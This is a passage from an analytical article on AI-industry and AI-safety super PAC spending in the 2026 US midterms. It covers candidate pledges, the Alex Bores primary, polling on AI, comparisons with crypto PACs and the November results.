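The campaigners then tried to make the endorsements more embarrassing. On 10 June the progressive group Demand Progress launched a website to track the super PAC's spending (Demand Progress, *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending*, 2026). Guardrails Alliance's satirical page *The endorsed* lists eight Democrats as items in Leading the Future's "shopping cart": the five who received the letter, plus Hoyle, Menendez and Torres. It cites Hoyle as one of the clearest examples of the super PAC's money reaching a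 congressional race.

The page is less reliable on what these Democrats believe. It calls Torres an outspoken opponent of AI safety legislation, although he had written some himself. It does not mention Hoyle's opposition to preemption.

QuitGPT, which organises a boycott of ChatGPT, asked politicians to sign a pledge to reject Leading the Future's money. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* says that more than 50 groups joined the campaign, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts signed the pledge, as did Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York, and House candidates Tom Perriello in Virginia and Angela Gonzales-Torres in California.

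Leading the Future was not backing any of these five, so they gave up nothing by signing. Gonzales-Torres also used the pledge against her opponent, Gomez. She said in a statement that any elected official who took the group's money had "sided with those profiting off our pain".

In the autumn Casar called on all Democrats to refuse the money. He said the effort to make the super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC" was having an effect, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). Democrats were becoming more willing to criticise the group, but the members it had already endorsed were still not giving up its help.

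Other candidates had little reason to disavow AI-industry money, because doing so could not stop the ads and silence was safer. Torres and Menendez had both said very little and won.

A promise to refuse AI PAC money could also still allow donations from AI investors. Jack Schlossberg, a Democrat running for Congress in Manhattan, advertised that he had taken no money from AI PACs, but Ron Conway, an OpenAI investor who helped fund Think Big, had donated directly to his campaign.

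### The race against Alex Bores

Schlossberg's primary, in New York's 12th District on 23 June, was the year's most expensive fight over AI. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. AI safety PACs spent more than that to support him.

Estimates of the total range from $21.3 million to $27 million. Sledge's lower figure covers the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First. The higher figure, from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), includes $19 million from all the pro-safety committees, the largest of which was Public First.

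Bores came second. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote, and Schlossberg was a distant third. Leading the Future had therefore kept its main target out of Congress, but Lasher's views on AI were much the same as Bores's. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

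Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that anger at the group's campaign had brought him close to winning. An NPR report carried by KERA News (2026) also found that the flood of ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile.

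Bores did become much better known, but Calvin's explanation is hard to test. Bores had perhaps $19 million of friendly advertising, which would lift almost any little-known candidate. Some of that money came in because Leading the Future had attacked him, so the attacks may have helped him by attracting donors even if few voters were angry about them. Separating these effects would require polls taken after the first attacks and before the friendly ads began.

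The defeat is also not clear evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher was already expected to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Leading the Future did not claim credit. When Axios asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to its article *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Calvin took this restraint as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. The group may also have seen no point in celebrating the election of another RAISE Act supporter.

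Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist, thought both networks had fallen short because Leading the Future had not stopped a supporter of regulation from winning, and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of AI safety. He doubted there would be another battle like it soon.

Two Republican primaries in Utah the same day gave mixed evidence on whether opposing the AI industry helped candidates. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator who had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under pressure from the White House, won his state Senate primary after making AI super PAC money an issue in his campaign. But Representative Blake Moore beat a challenger who had attacked him for not opposing a huge data centre project.

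### Attacks on candidates backed by AI safety PACs

Candidates backed by Public First, which opposed Leading the Future in the AI dispute, also drew criticism for that support. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, faced attacks over it from her primary opponent. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, was running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat. Saikat Chakrabarti, one of his opponents, criticised him over Public First's support.

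These attacks suggest that voters objected to more than Leading the Future's policies. Public First wants stronger rules and opposes preemption, positions that Foushee's and Wiener's critics might largely share. The critics objected that an AI company was helping to pay for the campaign. Many voters probably knew nothing else about either network.

The connection to Anthropic is looser than such attacks imply. Sledge reports that Anthropic donated to Public First's nonprofit arm on condition that none of the money went to elections. But if the nonprofit can pay for its policy work with that donation, it has more of its other funds free for politics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the super PAC network $1 million.

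The attacks did no obvious damage. Foushee won her primary, and Wiener was still in the race in October, when Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. By early summer, every candidate Public First had backed except Bores had won, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Leading the Future had done just as well, according to the same article. Of its 28 candidates, 25 had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jackson had lost.

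The safety groups also found that opposing Leading the Future helped them raise money. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, a period that included Bores's defeat. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group's organisers credited a backlash against the other side's spending. They had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports them, and Anthropic had reportedly given nothing more since its first $20 million. The surge in donations shows that some wealthy people were alarmed, but it is weak evidence about ordinary voters.

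### What the polls measured

Polls in 2026 found considerable unease about AI, though the answers depended on the question. In March, an NBC News poll found that 57% of voters believed AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In May, Leading the Future published its own poll, an online survey of 1,000 registered voters by RMG Research. It found that 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one. Among Republicans, 60% expected a positive impact.

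If both polls were accurate and measured similar groups of people, at least 9% of voters must have held both views. Someone can expect AI to do good on the whole and still worry more about a disaster, but it is more likely that the wording influenced some people, because a question that mentions risks brings them to mind in a way that one about "impact" does not. Leading the Future also had an obvious reason to publish an encouraging result.

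Young people were more pessimistic. In a Gallup survey, only 18% of Americans aged 14 to 29 said they felt hopeful about AI, although the youngest respondents could not vote in November.

In another Gallup survey, in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). On 3 November voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. But a person can vote against a data centre because it is noisy or might raise electricity bills, without having any opinion about AI safety law.

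Leading the Future's critics often said the public overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation. They were probably right, but the group also says it supports federal rules, so public support for regulation doesn't favor either side. A useful poll would ask whether Congress should be able to override state AI laws, and what voters would want in return.

Concern about AI was also growing from a low base. Blue Rose Research, the Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had gained importance faster than any other. It still ranked only 29th, Rogelberg reported in June. Transformer had emphasised the rise in May, while Kovacevich said he was not convinced that AI was "a top priority for voters". Both were right about the spring, but AI mattered more by October, after several widely reported incidents of AI systems misbehaving and a campaign in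 which data centres came up often.

None of these polls asked whether an AI-funded ad would make anyone less likely to support a candidate. Marc Veasey, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told Axios in the spring that his colleagues liked to campaign against super PAC money, but he didn't think "that many people are ... moved by it." Axios's review of the primaries found that campaigning against super PAC money had mixed results. It worked for some progressives who focused on AIPAC, but AI and crypto groups mostly got the candidates they wanted.

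Veasey was relying on his own impressions and spoke before the data centre issue peaked. But his view fits the primaries better than the idea of a general revolt against AI money does. Menendez and Hoyle both easily beat opponents who criticised their corporate supporters.

### Why crypto money met less resistance in 2024

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, which spent close to $200 million in the 2024 elections and won most of its races. According to The Argument, Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, both of whom lost.

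Fairshake's ads did not mention cryptocurrency. A columnist in Fortune (2024) doubted that a "crypto voter" existed and suspected that the industry agreed. Because few voters had strong views about crypto, a candidate who accepted Fairshake's help gave opponents little to attack.

According to Transformer, AI money met more resistance than crypto money because voters care more about AI. This is plausible, since opponents can easily connect AI money to jobs, children or electricity bills, as Monique DeSpain's ad against Hoyle did. It is harder to explain why anyone in Oregon should object to a donor who wants different rules for digital tokens. Leading the Future's ads avoided AI just as Fairshake's had avoided crypto, but by 2026 reporters and opponents were looking for this tactic.

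Fairshake's success in 2024 owed a lot to choosing candidates who were likely to win anyway, though, which weakens the contrast. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that 82% of the candidates endorsed that year by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, had at least a 75% chance of winning beforehand.

Crypto spending also had poor results in 2026. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the group's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Brown ran for the Senate again and this time won, despite $64 million of crypto spending against him.

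The national swing against Republicans explains more of who won in 2026 than public attitudes to AI do, though those attitudes probably explain why candidates had to answer questions about Leading the Future's support. Technology money did worse than in 2024, but if hostility to AI were the main reason, crypto groups should have escaped most of the damage, and they did not. The largest November spending by Fairshake, a crypto group, backed Republicans, who lost almost everywhere that year.

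### Leading the Future's donors and its autumn campaign

By September Leading the Future was having more trouble with its donors than with its endorsees. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, withdrew a $25 million donation at the end of the month after pressure from technology workers, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). In October a Politico newsletter quoted Jay Carney, who works for Ron Conway, as saying that Conway regretted giving the group money. Filings published that week showed that the group had received no donations between July and September.

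In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, an edition of Transformer's weekly briefing, Hashim and Irwin (2026) argue that Leading the Future made the mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating the Democrats among them. They also think Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, underestimated how angry OpenAI's staff would be. But their main explanation for the group's setbacks is that it "placed the wrong bet on the future" by supporting preemption without an equivalent federal standard, when voters wanted regulation.

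Transformer was not neutral, given who funds it, and its reporting had reportedly helped to stir up the OpenAI staff. The facts are solid, because the filings are public and Curi reported Brockman's withdrawal independently, but the explanation is more open to doubt. Brockman gave way to his employees rather than to voters, and a company whose staff can easily move to a competitor has to take their complaints seriously even if the public is indifferent. Conway is a Democratic donor who had several possible reasons to regret funding an organisation with close ties to Trump's supporters.

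Losing Brockman's money hurt more than losing Conway's goodwill. The withdrawn $25 million equaled everything Brockman and his wife had given Leading the Future in 2025, while Conway had given Think Big only about half a million dollars.

By mid-October, the group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million on races and still had more than $20 million. In May, it and the nonprofit Build American AI had planned to spend $140 million on the midterms. Some of the difference is the nonprofit's spending on issue advertising, which these totals exclude, but the election campaign was still much smaller than the announcements had suggested.

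Leading the Future's choice of candidates had also become harder to connect to its purpose. Most of the $4.65 million it spent in the month before the filing deadline went to uncompetitive races. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin read this as a sign that the group had strayed from its purpose. A kinder reading is that it meant what it had said about working with people who wanted federal rules, which would also fit its support for Hoyle. The simplest explanation is that Moran was very likely to win.

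The safety groups began to attack Leading the Future's candidates directly. Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, announced $1.2 million of ads in October against two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez. Another new group, the Democratic super PAC Tomorrow Together, spent $4 million on ads against four vulnerable House Republicans who had sided with the AI industry, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). Its founders believed voters were angrier about AI than either party realised.

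That month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

Leading the Future mostly stayed out of close races in the general election, spending about $10 million, most of it on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, and the campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen said they had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". But Leading the Future had been backing safe incumbents since the spring, so AI's unpopularity can explain only part of its caution.

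Its main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham. Counts of the AI money behind her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Building the Future, a new super PAC that Leading the Future had set up to promote data centres, spent $400,000 supporting her. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" and ran ads that portrayed her as more interested in promoting the president's data centre than in lowering the cost of living.

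Graham's loss to Andrews best supports the view that AI money hurt a candidate. The race was competitive, the sums were large, and Andrews had made data centres a central part of her campaign. But she might well have won without the nickname, since Republicans also lost Senate seats that night in places where little of the spending came from AI groups. In Kansas, another conservative state, Roger Marshall lost after AI groups had spent just $81,000 supporting him.

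There is less evidence from House races. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina, and Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her. Buckhout lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The three races where Guardrails Alliance had announced its October ads were all too close to call the morning after the election.

Gomez's race was the most interesting of these, because both candidates were Democrats and so the swing against Republicans could not affect the result. He was one of the five members who received the April letter, and Gonzales-Torres had signed the pledge against the groups backing him. A close result would still not prove much about AI money, because Gomez had nearly lost to another left-wing Democrat in 2022, before any AI super PAC existed.

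Most of the other Democrats Leading the Future backed were not at risk of losing. White's *Election results* reports that Gottheimer and Torres won within minutes of each other on election night, and neither seat was ever in doubt.

Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were what it called AI boosters. This seems to support Public First's claim, but those members held vulnerable seats in a bad year for their party, and Republicans are generally friendlier to data centres than Democrats are. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of boosters among Republicans who survived in similar seats.

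White's totals also need careful reading. Crypto and AI groups were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called and spent $74.7 million on that side, but more than four-fifths of that was crypto money in Ohio.

The safety groups' own results are the strongest reason to doubt that voters were punishing Leading the Future in particular. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November in a district that had been redrawn to favour his party. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who lost to a Democrat. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans lost whichever side of the AI dispute had supported them. If voters had wanted to punish only the opponents of AI regulation, they would have spared the Republicans Public First had helped.
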